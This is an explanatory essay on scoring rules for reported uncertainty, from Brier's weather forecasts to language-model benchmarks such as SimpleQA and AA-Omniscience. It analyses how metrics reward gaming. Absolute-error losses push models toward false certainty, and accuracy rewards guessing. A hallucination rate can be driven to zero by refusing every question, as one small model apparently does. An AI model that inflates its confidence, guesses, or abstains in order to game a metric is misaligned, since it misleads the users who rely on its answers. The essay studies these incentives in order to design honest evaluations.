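# When uncertainty metrics stop being honest once models are optimized against them

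## What makes an uncertainty metric reward honesty

An uncertainty metric is a formula that scores how well a forecaster or an AI system reports its own uncertainty. For example, a weather service might report a 70% chance of rain, or a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, might answer a question and add that it is 70% sure. Other systems give a range that should contain the answer, or decline to answer. Once the outcome is known, the metric computes a score from the report and the outcome. People use these scores to compare systems and to train them.

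An uncertainty metric rewards honesty if a system gets its best score by reporting the probability its evidence supports. Some metrics instead give a better score to a different report, such as a claim of certainty. This matters most when a training procedure adjusts a model to improve its score, or a developer keeps whichever model scores best, because reports then drift towards whatever the metric rewards. Statisticians worked out the theory long before language models existed, and the core of it takes a few lines of algebra.

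### Origins in weather forecasting

Meteorologists were the first to face this problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". He wrote that it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyze the weather. He proposed asking forecasters for probabilities and scoring them by their squared distance from the outcome.

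Brier illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. The forecasts scored 0.19, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong every time). A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", while the usual version today counts only one of them, which halves all these numbers. He wrote that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

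I. J. Good had the basic idea of the general theory in 1952, and McCarthy characterized all such scores for finite sets of outcomes in 1956. Murphy and Epstein analyzed hedging in 1967, and Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" a year later. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that by the 1970s the scores had uses in meteorology, economics and psychology, and Savage had made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) extended the theory to forecasts of almost any kind. Later papers usually cite the 2007 journal version.

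### Propriety and strict propriety

A scoring rule is a function S(r, x) that gives a number to a reported probability r once the outcome x is in, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a language model the event is usually "this answer is correct". If the event has probability p, a report of r has the expected score

E(r, p) = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

Suppose that lower scores are better. The rule is **proper** if

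E(p, p) ≤ E(r, p) for every p and every r,

and **strictly proper** if the two sides are equal only when r = p. Under a proper rule, no report beats the true probability on average. Under a strictly proper rule, no other report even ties with it. Gneiting and Raftery write the inequality the other way round because they treat scores as rewards, which changes nothing of substance.

The Brier score is (r − x)². Its expected value is

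p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain r, so the choice of report does not affect it. The squared term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper. The squared term is also the average penalty for a misreport, which is 0.01 for being off by 0.1 and 0.09 for being off by 0.3.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what actually happened, and here higher is better. Its expected value is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r), and the slope of that expression in r is

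p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the expected score peaks only at r = p. (If p is exactly 0 or 1, the peak is at that end of the scale.) The two scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme mistakes. A report of 1 for something that turns out false receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score.

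### Whose probability?

Both proofs depend on a number p, which for a human forecaster is a belief. Jolliffe and Stephenson note in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the common phrase "true probability" can mislead here, since two forecasters may hold different beliefs about the same event and both be honest.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, meaning degrees of confidence in propositions, though they find the current evidence inconclusive. They also see a distinct possibility that, even if models have credences, researchers' claims about particular ones are generally false, because the measuring techniques may not track them.

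The inequality holds even if a model has no beliefs or intentions. Among the questions a model cannot tell apart with the information it has, it gets some share p right. That share is the best estimate available to the model, and an honest report equals it. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) make the same point about incentives in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. In their analysis, the best-scoring report depends on the shape of the scoring function, whether the search for it is done by a calculating agent or by gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) also extends the argument from forecasters to statistical models.

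This definition separates being honest from being well informed. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, distinguishes the two by defining an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the probability that all the available documents would support and the probability supported by the documents the model retrieved. The reporting gap is the difference between the probability supported by the retrieved documents and the probability the model reports. Suppose all the available documents would support 80%, the retrieved documents support 60%, and the model reports 90%. The information gap is 20 points and the reporting gap is 30. If the model had reported 60%, it would have been honest but underinformed. Strict propriety concerns the reporting gap, because it makes 60% the only report with the best expected score given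 what the model retrieved.

Another approach does not use outcomes. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines the faithfulness of a response as 1 minus the average gap between how decisively the model asserts each claim and its internal confidence in that claim. A model that is internally certain of a falsehood and states it flatly gets a perfect score. This is a reasonable notion of sincerity, but unlike a scoring rule, which needs only the report and the outcome, it depends on a trustworthy measure of internal confidence, which is what Keeling and Street doubt.

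Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, stress that the true distribution is never known outside simulations. A single report of 70% followed by a wrong answer therefore cannot show whether the report was honest, and the score has to be averaged over many questions to be informative.

### Absolute error and a true probability of 0.7

Squaring the error matters because the plain distance |r − x| between the report and the outcome does not reward honesty. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, call this rule "apparently reasonable" and then show its flaw. Its expected value, r + p − 2pr, is a straight line in r, so it is lowest at one end. The best report is 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever p is below it. At exactly one half, every report does equally well.

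Here are the expected losses for a model whose answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. The last column is the natural-log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

| Reported confidence | Absolute error | Brier score | Negative log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

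Under absolute error, honest reporting has an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting certainty has an expected loss of only 0.30. Under the Brier score, honest reporting has the lower expected loss, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 for false certainty.

Under absolute error, a small increase in the reported confidence r lowers the penalty if the answer is right and raises it by the same amount if the answer is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 1. Under the Brier score, the reduction is proportional to 1 − r and the rise is proportional to r, so the reduction shrinks and the rise grows as the report increases. Weighted by their probabilities, the two balance when r equals p, the true probability of being right. Jolliffe and Stephenson turn this into a general test, in which a proper score must have a ratio of rise to reduction equal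 to r/(1 − r). For absolute error the ratio is always 1. The two scores also differ because squared error draws reports towards the mean of the outcomes, while absolute error draws them towards the median, which is one or zero when the outcomes are all ones and zeros.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) shows how easy the mistake is to make. The paper tested whether training a model to agree with users' wrong answers spoils its confidence estimates, and found a small effect that was not statistically significant. An appendix on possible remedies proposes adding a penalty to the training reward, with the stated aim of discouraging inflated confidence. The penalty is the absolute difference between the model's probability for its chosen option and 1 if that option is correct, or 0 if it is wrong.

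On every question where the model has a better than even chance of being right, the penalty is smallest on average at full confidence, so it would reward the inflation it is meant to prevent. Sahoo is right that the penalty on any single question vanishes when confidence matches the outcome, but the model does not know the outcome when it commits to a confidence. Sahoo's models answered about 55% of the test questions correctly. If such a model could not tell which of its answers were correct, its average penalty per question would be 0.495 if it always reported 0.55, and 0.45 if it always reported 1. Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome would fix this. Sahoo only sketched the penalty and ran no experiment with it.

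### Ties, and how strict propriety gets lost

Absolute error can reward a dishonest report over an honest one. Other scores give honest reports the best expected result, but some dishonest reports do equally well. The standard example is the ordinary error rate. Suppose an evaluator reads any confidence above 0.5 as "the answer is right" and anything lower as "the answer is wrong", then counts mistakes. If the true probability is 0.7, the honest report leads to a mistake 30% of the time, and so do reports of 0.51 and 1. The error rate is proper because no report does better than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because other reports can tie with it. Ferrer and Ramos explain that the tie occurs because the error rate tests the probabilities at a single decision threshold, so any two reports on the same side of it are interchangeable.

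A tie between reports is harmless if the forecaster has no other motive. But when a model is being trained, the rest of the training process determines which of the tied reports it learns to give. If the people who rate its answers even slightly prefer a confident tone, scoring the model on error rate won't counteract that preference.

The solution is to test many thresholds at once. Suppose each user acts on the model's answer only if its confidence r exceeds their own threshold t. Acting on a wrong answer gives a loss of t, and failing to act on a right one gives a loss of 1 − t. Averaging the loss over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives r²/2 when the answer is wrong and (1 − r)²/2 when it is right, which is half the Brier score. If a model claims a confidence of 1 when its chance of being right is 0.7, it misleads every user whose threshold lies between 0.7 and 1 into acting, and each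 of these bad decisions adds to its expected loss. Ferrer and Ramos describe both the Brier and the log score as weighted averages over decisions of this sort. The log score puts more weight on the extreme thresholds.

Strict propriety is also fragile. Small and sensible-looking changes to a score can remove it:

- **Reporting in bands.** Mitchell and Ferro consider forecasters who must name a range of probabilities, which the evaluator then scores by the Brier score of its midpoint. This is proper only if the bands are equally wide. If one band runs from 1/8 to 1/4 and the next from 1/4 to 1/2, a forecaster who believes 0.27 does better by naming the lower band, whose midpoint of about 0.19 is closer to 0.27 than the upper band's 0.375.
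- **Rescaling.** Evaluators like to express a score relative to that of a forecaster who always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such "skill scores" are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so on a test with thousands of questions this is a minor worry.
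- **A bonus for confidence.** Lovén and colleagues study agents that gain from reporting high confidence, for example because a human supervisor then lets them act alone. They show that any reward that varies with the report, added to a strictly proper score, destroys its strict propriety. In the simplest case, subtract 0.2r from the Brier loss. The best report moves from p to p + 0.1, so a model with a true probability of 0.7 now does best by reporting 0.8.

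The last case is probably the most relevant to AI training, where a confidence score is rarely the only term in the reward.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score can come from calibration, discrimination or both, and many AI metrics measure only one of the two. Calibration means that among the cases given confidence c, a fraction c turn out true. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

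Brier's paper already contains a calibration check, which compares the stated probabilities in 85 rain forecasts with how often rain followed. When forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale, and added that forecasts could match the observed frequencies well and still not be useful.

Murphy made this exact in 1973. Group the forecasts by the value reported, so that a share wₖ of them reported the value rₖ and the event happened in a fraction fₖ of that group. Let f be the base rate. Then the average Brier score equals

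Σ wₖ(rₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination and is subtracted, so more of it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so the forecaster can't affect it. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets reliability as how much the score would improve if every reported value were replaced with the event's observed frequency for that value. Resolution is then how much better those corrected forecasts would score than always reporting the base rate.

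Three hypothetical models each answer 70% of questions correctly. The first reports a confidence of 0.7 every time. The second can distinguish an easier half of the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, from a harder half, where it is right 50% of the time, and it reports 0.9 and 0.5. The third makes the same distinction but reports confidence that is too high, with 1 on the easier half and 0.7 on the harder half.

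| Model | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.195 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its constant confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. The third is overconfident but still more useful than the first, and it gets a better Brier score. A metric that measured only calibration would rate the first model equal to the second and better than the third. Expected calibration error, the most common calibration metric in machine learning, has this weakness.

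Calibration metrics can also give their best value to reports that aren't honest. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and can tell easy questions from hard ones, but reports 0.7 for both. Its reports leave out information it has, yet it is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score penalizes the lost discrimination, here by 0.04 per question. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits into calibration and discrimination terms in a similar way, so this protection isn't limited to squared error.

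Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration metrics should be used only to diagnose faults during development, not to judge how good a model's probabilities are. One reason to accept this strong position is that, as Zhu and Ebert point out, a forecaster can in principle always correct poor calibration afterwards with statistics, but cannot create discrimination that way. Someone who has to use the third model without recalibrating it still has reason to want its calibration error reported. For choosing between models, though, a single proper score is clearer than separate calibration and accuracy figures, which can favor different models.

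### Training targets and selection targets

Gneiting and Raftery describe two uses for scoring rules that apply directly to AI. One is to fit a model by adjusting its parameters to optimize the average score, which makes the metric a training target. The other is to rank finished forecasting systems, which makes the metric a selection target.

Confidence is now a common training target. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score into a loss for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The loss applies to verbalized confidence, the probability of being correct that a language model states with its answer. The paper proves that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available confidence value closest to its true chance of being correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a proper scoring rule in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce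 highly rewarded outputs more often.

Suppose an answer has a true probability p = 0.7 of being correct, and the model reports confidence r. If the training loss is absolute error, its expected slope is −0.4 at every value of r, so each update pushes r upwards until it reaches 1. This produces overconfidence without any deliberate strategy. The expected slope of the Brier score is 2(r − 0.7), which pushes r towards 0.7 from either side and is zero at that honest value. But unlike a rain forecaster, who cannot change the weather, a language model in training can change its answers and therefore p itself. Propriety determines which report is best for a given p, but not how training changes p.

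Using a metric to select among models changes which model is kept without changing any of them. Suppose a laboratory trains twenty versions of a model, all right 70% of the time, and picks the one with the lowest absolute error. It ends up with the most overconfident version, even though none of them was trained on the metric. If it builds the next generation from that version and selects again, the effect accumulates much as it would in training. Selection is limited to the variation already among the candidates, so its effect is weaker than training's when the pool is small but strong when the pool is large.

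Selecting models by score also brings in luck, because a proper score favours honesty only on average and a test has a finite number of questions. For example, if one model always reports 0.7 and another always reports 1, and both are right 70% of the time, the Brier score favours the honest one by 0.09 per question in expectation. On a test of ten independent questions, the overclaiming model scores better whenever it gets at most one wrong, which happens about 15% of the time. With a hundred questions, the chance that it scores better falls well below one in a thousand.

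## Accuracy, hallucination rates and penalties for wrong answers

In the spring of 1884 John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a particular district in the coming hours. He was right 96.6% of the time. These are the counts:

| | A tornado struck | No tornado struck |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

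The percentage is right, since 28 + 2,680 makes 2,708 correct forecasts. But the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out the same year that someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2%. There were only 51 tornadoes, and Finley scored lower because his 72 false alarms outnumbered the 28 tornadoes he correctly forecast.

His forecasts were still useful. When Finley warned of a tornado, one followed 28% of the time, and when he didn't, one followed 0.85% of the time. Because both figures are below one half, a forecaster would maximize accuracy by never warning of a tornado. If Finley had instead announced 28% and 0.85% as probabilities (he could only have known those exact figures in hindsight), his Brier score would have been 0.0153, which is better than the 0.0182 for announcing zero every time.

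### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Accuracy is also the usual headline metric for language models that answer questions, though there it encourages guessing rather than abstaining. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing has an expected score of p and abstaining has an expected score of 0, so guessing has the higher expected score even if p is 1%.

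Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that evaluating models by accuracy is a large part of why they still hallucinate, or produce confident, plausible falsehoods. They say the errors begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. They prove that pretraining creates errors even if the text contains no falsehoods. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no learnable pattern. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases, but a developer who chooses between versions by accuracy has no reason to keep the one that does.

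Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to see how common such scoring is. They include GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam; SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for expressing uncertainty. The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades chat responses on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful response and 5 or 6 to a fair response containing hallucinations, so a model may still score higher by making something up. The survey covers only the benchmarks that the leaderboards feature most prominently. One of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection of tests at Stanford, in which "I don't know" is the correct answer to some questions.

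The same paper compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions twice, first as written and then with an added line saying that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
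| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so the first comparison mostly measured how readily each model guessed.

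GPT-5-mini also seems to have been right to abstain. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by 61.7 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 points, so about 9% of the extra answers were correct. A user who takes answers at face value would rather not have them.

### How a penalty sets a threshold

The traditional remedy, familiar from school exams, is to subtract marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. Answering then has an expected score of

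p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if p > L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives

L = t/(1 − t).

If the penalty L for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Accuracy has no penalty (L = 0), so its threshold is zero. An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving credit equal to the threshold t for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% likely to be right.

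This rewards honesty only about whether p is above or below t. An answer given under a penalty of 3 shows that the model's estimated chance of being right is above 75%, but the estimate could be 76% or 99%. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, like the error rate in the previous section. A user who needs 90% certainty can't tell which answers to rely on.

### Telling the model the penalty

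Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each benchmark question, which they call an "open rubric". With a "closed rubric", the model must answer without being told how wrong answers are scored. They suggest adding open rubrics to the main benchmarks developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

Their experiment tests which kind of benchmark would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this on the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the average score per question for penalties 0 and 1, without and then with the safeguard.

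| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when the rubric was stated, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

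The second column is weaker evidence than it looks. Abstaining has no benefit when the penalty is zero, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points there come from having a second try and don't show that abstaining has stopped lowering accuracy.

The third column suggests that much of the benefit comes from the penalty, whether or not the model knows about it. With a hidden penalty of 1, all four models already score higher with the safeguard than without it, and the gain is larger than under the stated penalty for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating the penalty makes the test fairer. It raised Grok 4's score without any safeguard from 0.02 to 0.22, presumably because some of its earlier wrong answers were guesses that it would have held back if it had known about the penalty.

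### SimpleQA's F-score and its moving threshold

SimpleQA came with a metric of its own that was meant to discourage guessing. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the share of its attempted questions that it gets right. If C is the number correct, A the number attempted and N the number of questions, this works out as

F = 2C/(N + A).

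A wrong answer lowers the score because it raises A but not C, while an abstention changes neither. One more answer with probability p of being right changes the expected score to 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1). This exceeds the current score F only if p > C/(N + A), which equals F/2.

So the threshold depends on how well the model is already doing, and it never rises above 50%. From the figures above, Gemini 3 Pro has an F-score of about 0.71 on the plain questions and should answer whenever it is more than 36% likely to be right. For o4-mini, with an F-score of 0.21, the threshold is about 10%, and a model that has got nothing right so far should attempt everything. Weaker models therefore have more reason to guess, although a user's tolerance for wrong answers doesn't depend on how many other questions the model can answer.

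Still, the F-score is an improvement on accuracy. It ranks GPT-5-mini (0.23) above o4-mini (0.21) on the plain questions. Guessing also lowers GPT-5-mini's F-score, because about 9% of the extra answers were right, below the threshold of about 12%. But the score falls only to 0.22, even though wrong answers rose from 21% to 77% of all questions.

### The hallucination rate rewards silence

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, took a different approach. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and they built a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells each model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of the headline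 results is the hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not get right. The formula is meant to measure how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. That is worth measuring, but the formula has a serious flaw as a target.

If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40, its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to the 40 questions it skipped, it has 90 right and 10 wrong, and its rate is 10 out of 10, or 100%. The model is more useful and gives the same number of wrong answers, but its hallucination rate has gone from good to the worst possible.

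This holds for single answers too. Replacing an abstention with a wrong answer adds one to the numerator, and replacing it with a right answer subtracts one from the denominator. Either way the rate goes up, unless the answer is right and the model had no wrong answers. So a model can't lower its rate by answering, even when it is certain. Refusing every question gives a rate of 0%. The model in the example could also halve its rate from 20% to 10% by abstaining on the 50 questions it answered correctly.

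The hallucination rate can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. In the original results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%. Jackson and colleagues placed Haiku among the models with "higher reliability" and less knowledge. But Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (26% of the 84% it didn't get right), which is more than the 16% it answered correctly. Grok 4 gave about as many right answers as wrong ones, so an answer from Grok 4 was more likely to be correct than one from Haiku.

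### Small models with very low rates

On a September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, is small enough to run in a phone's memory. Artificial Analysis explained in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) that the model declines to answer the vast majority of the questions.

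A user on the model's download page asked whether it was a mistake that such a small model beat the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and called it almost the ideal "Knowledge Retrieval Engine". A reply, apparently from OpenBMB, said that a small model can get a low hallucination rate by often refusing to answer, and that nobody should read the result as a sign that the model leads in knowledge. The developers had not advertised the result for this reason.

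Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which is 100 times the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. MiniCPM5-1B scored −1. Given its hallucination rate of 1%, this means it got at most about 1% of the questions right. Its refusals may well accurately reflect what it can answer, since a model of this size can probably answer very few of the questions. But its hallucination rate would be just as low if it could answer many of them and refused anyway.

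A larger version, MiniCPM5-2B, has more mixed results. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempts 29% of the questions and gets 8% of the full set right, with a hallucination rate of 22% and a net score of −12. Qwen3.5 9B is twice as accurate but attempts many more questions and scores −53. Still, only about 28% of MiniCPM5-2B's attempts are right, and answering improves the net score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so the model would have scored higher, at 0, if it had answered no questions.

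### What the net score adds

The net score is the penalty rule with L = 1, so it encourages a model to answer whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. When the model in the example learns 40 more answers, its net score rises from 40 to 80, as it should.

A model that refuses every question scores 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused all 6,000 questions would have ranked fourth. They argue that such refusal is rare in practice because the lowest attempt rate among their models was 42%, but those models did not include MiniCPM5-1B, which came out six months later.

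I would not call a zero for silence a fault in itself, though.

If a user loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse for them than no model. The net score is inadequate on its own because it can be near zero both for a model that gives no answers and for one that is right and wrong equally often.

The leading models' net scores have since risen well above zero. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses a revised and harder set of 3,000 questions. In a copy from around the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the top net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

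The missing numbers can be calculated from the formulas. Claude Fable 5.1 must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, must have been right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top three by net score, so it can't have been right on more than about half the questions. A developer could truthfully advertise any of these three models as the best, depending on the metric.

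Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into one overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, and that ranking doesn't use the net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. With A for accuracy and W for the share of wrong answers, a model earns

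10A + 5(1 − W/(1 − A))

points out of a possible 15. A model that refuses every question earns 5. The model with 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 abstentions earns 5 + 4 = 9 points. After it learns the other 40 answers, it earns 9 + 0 = 9 points, so the extra knowledge is worth nothing.

Differentiating the formula shows that replacing an abstention with an answer raises the index on average only if the answer's chance of being right exceeds 1/(3 − 2A − H), where H is the hallucination rate. For a model that knows almost nothing and nearly always abstains, the threshold is about 33%. For a model with Claude Fable 5.1's figures, it is about 105%, which no answer can reach. Such a model would lower its index by replacing an abstention with an answer that is certainly right, even though the index's separate components seem to reward both knowledge and restraint. It would still raise its index by correcting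 a wrong answer.

### Averaging the penalties gives back the probability

In the previous section, averaging a loss over all decision thresholds gave half the Brier score. Averaging the penalties for wrong answers similarly produces a reward for training models.

Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence c. An examiner could count the model as answering on every exam whose threshold t is below c, and as abstaining on the rest. On each exam the model answers, it earns 1 if the answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. The examiner then averages the results over all thresholds, weighting each threshold by some w(t).

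With the weight 2(1 − t), which adds up to 1 over the range from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

The factor (1 − t) cancels the denominator of the penalty, which would otherwise grow without limit as t approaches 1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score of the pair is

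p(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is the Brier score's penalty for a misreport, so the pair is strictly proper too. The best attainable score, p², also rises with p, so the model scores higher by finding a more reliable answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains models with this reward.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Any continuous, non-negative weight gives a pair of rewards, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, as long as the integral for right answers is finite. Under these rewards, no stated confidence has a higher expected score than the honest one, and a better chance of being right never lowers the best attainable expected score. If the weight is positive at every threshold, the honest confidence is the only best one. By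 contrast, the usual training reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so every confidence scores the same.

The choice of weight determines which misreports of confidence are penalized most. If the examiner weights all thresholds equally, a right answer given with confidence c earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c), which falls without limit as c approaches 1. With these scores, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.13 on average by saying 90% and 0.05 by saying 50%. With the weight 2(1 − t), both misreports lose 0.04. Equal weights suit a setting where false certainty is especially dangerous, but they penalize underconfidence less than overconfidence.

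The four penalties from the open-rubric experiment are not enough to achieve this on their own. A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer at penalties of 0 and 1 and abstain at 3 and 9, and so should a model with a 55% chance. Together, the four exams sort the model's confidence into the bands 0–50%, 50–75%, 75–90% and 90–100%, and all beliefs within a band score the same.

### Do stated penalties match what errors really cost?

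An open rubric shows what the examiner wants, but the examiner still has to choose the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues note that the harm an error does depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator, and overestimating that limit is worse than underestimating it. A uniform penalty for wrong answers doesn't account for either difference.

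Suppose a benchmark awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If a model trained on it has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, answering earns an expected 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, which is better than abstaining. But for a user to whom a wrong answer does 9 times as much harm as a right one does good, the same answer has an expected value of 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.

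Abstaining may also harm users, who then have to look elsewhere or act without an answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer loses L and abstaining loses a, then answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right, p, satisfies p > (L − a)/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 75% if abstaining does no harm (a = 0) and 50% if it hurts as much as a right answer helps (a = 1). In the second case, a rubric that scores abstaining as 0 would make the model abstain too often.

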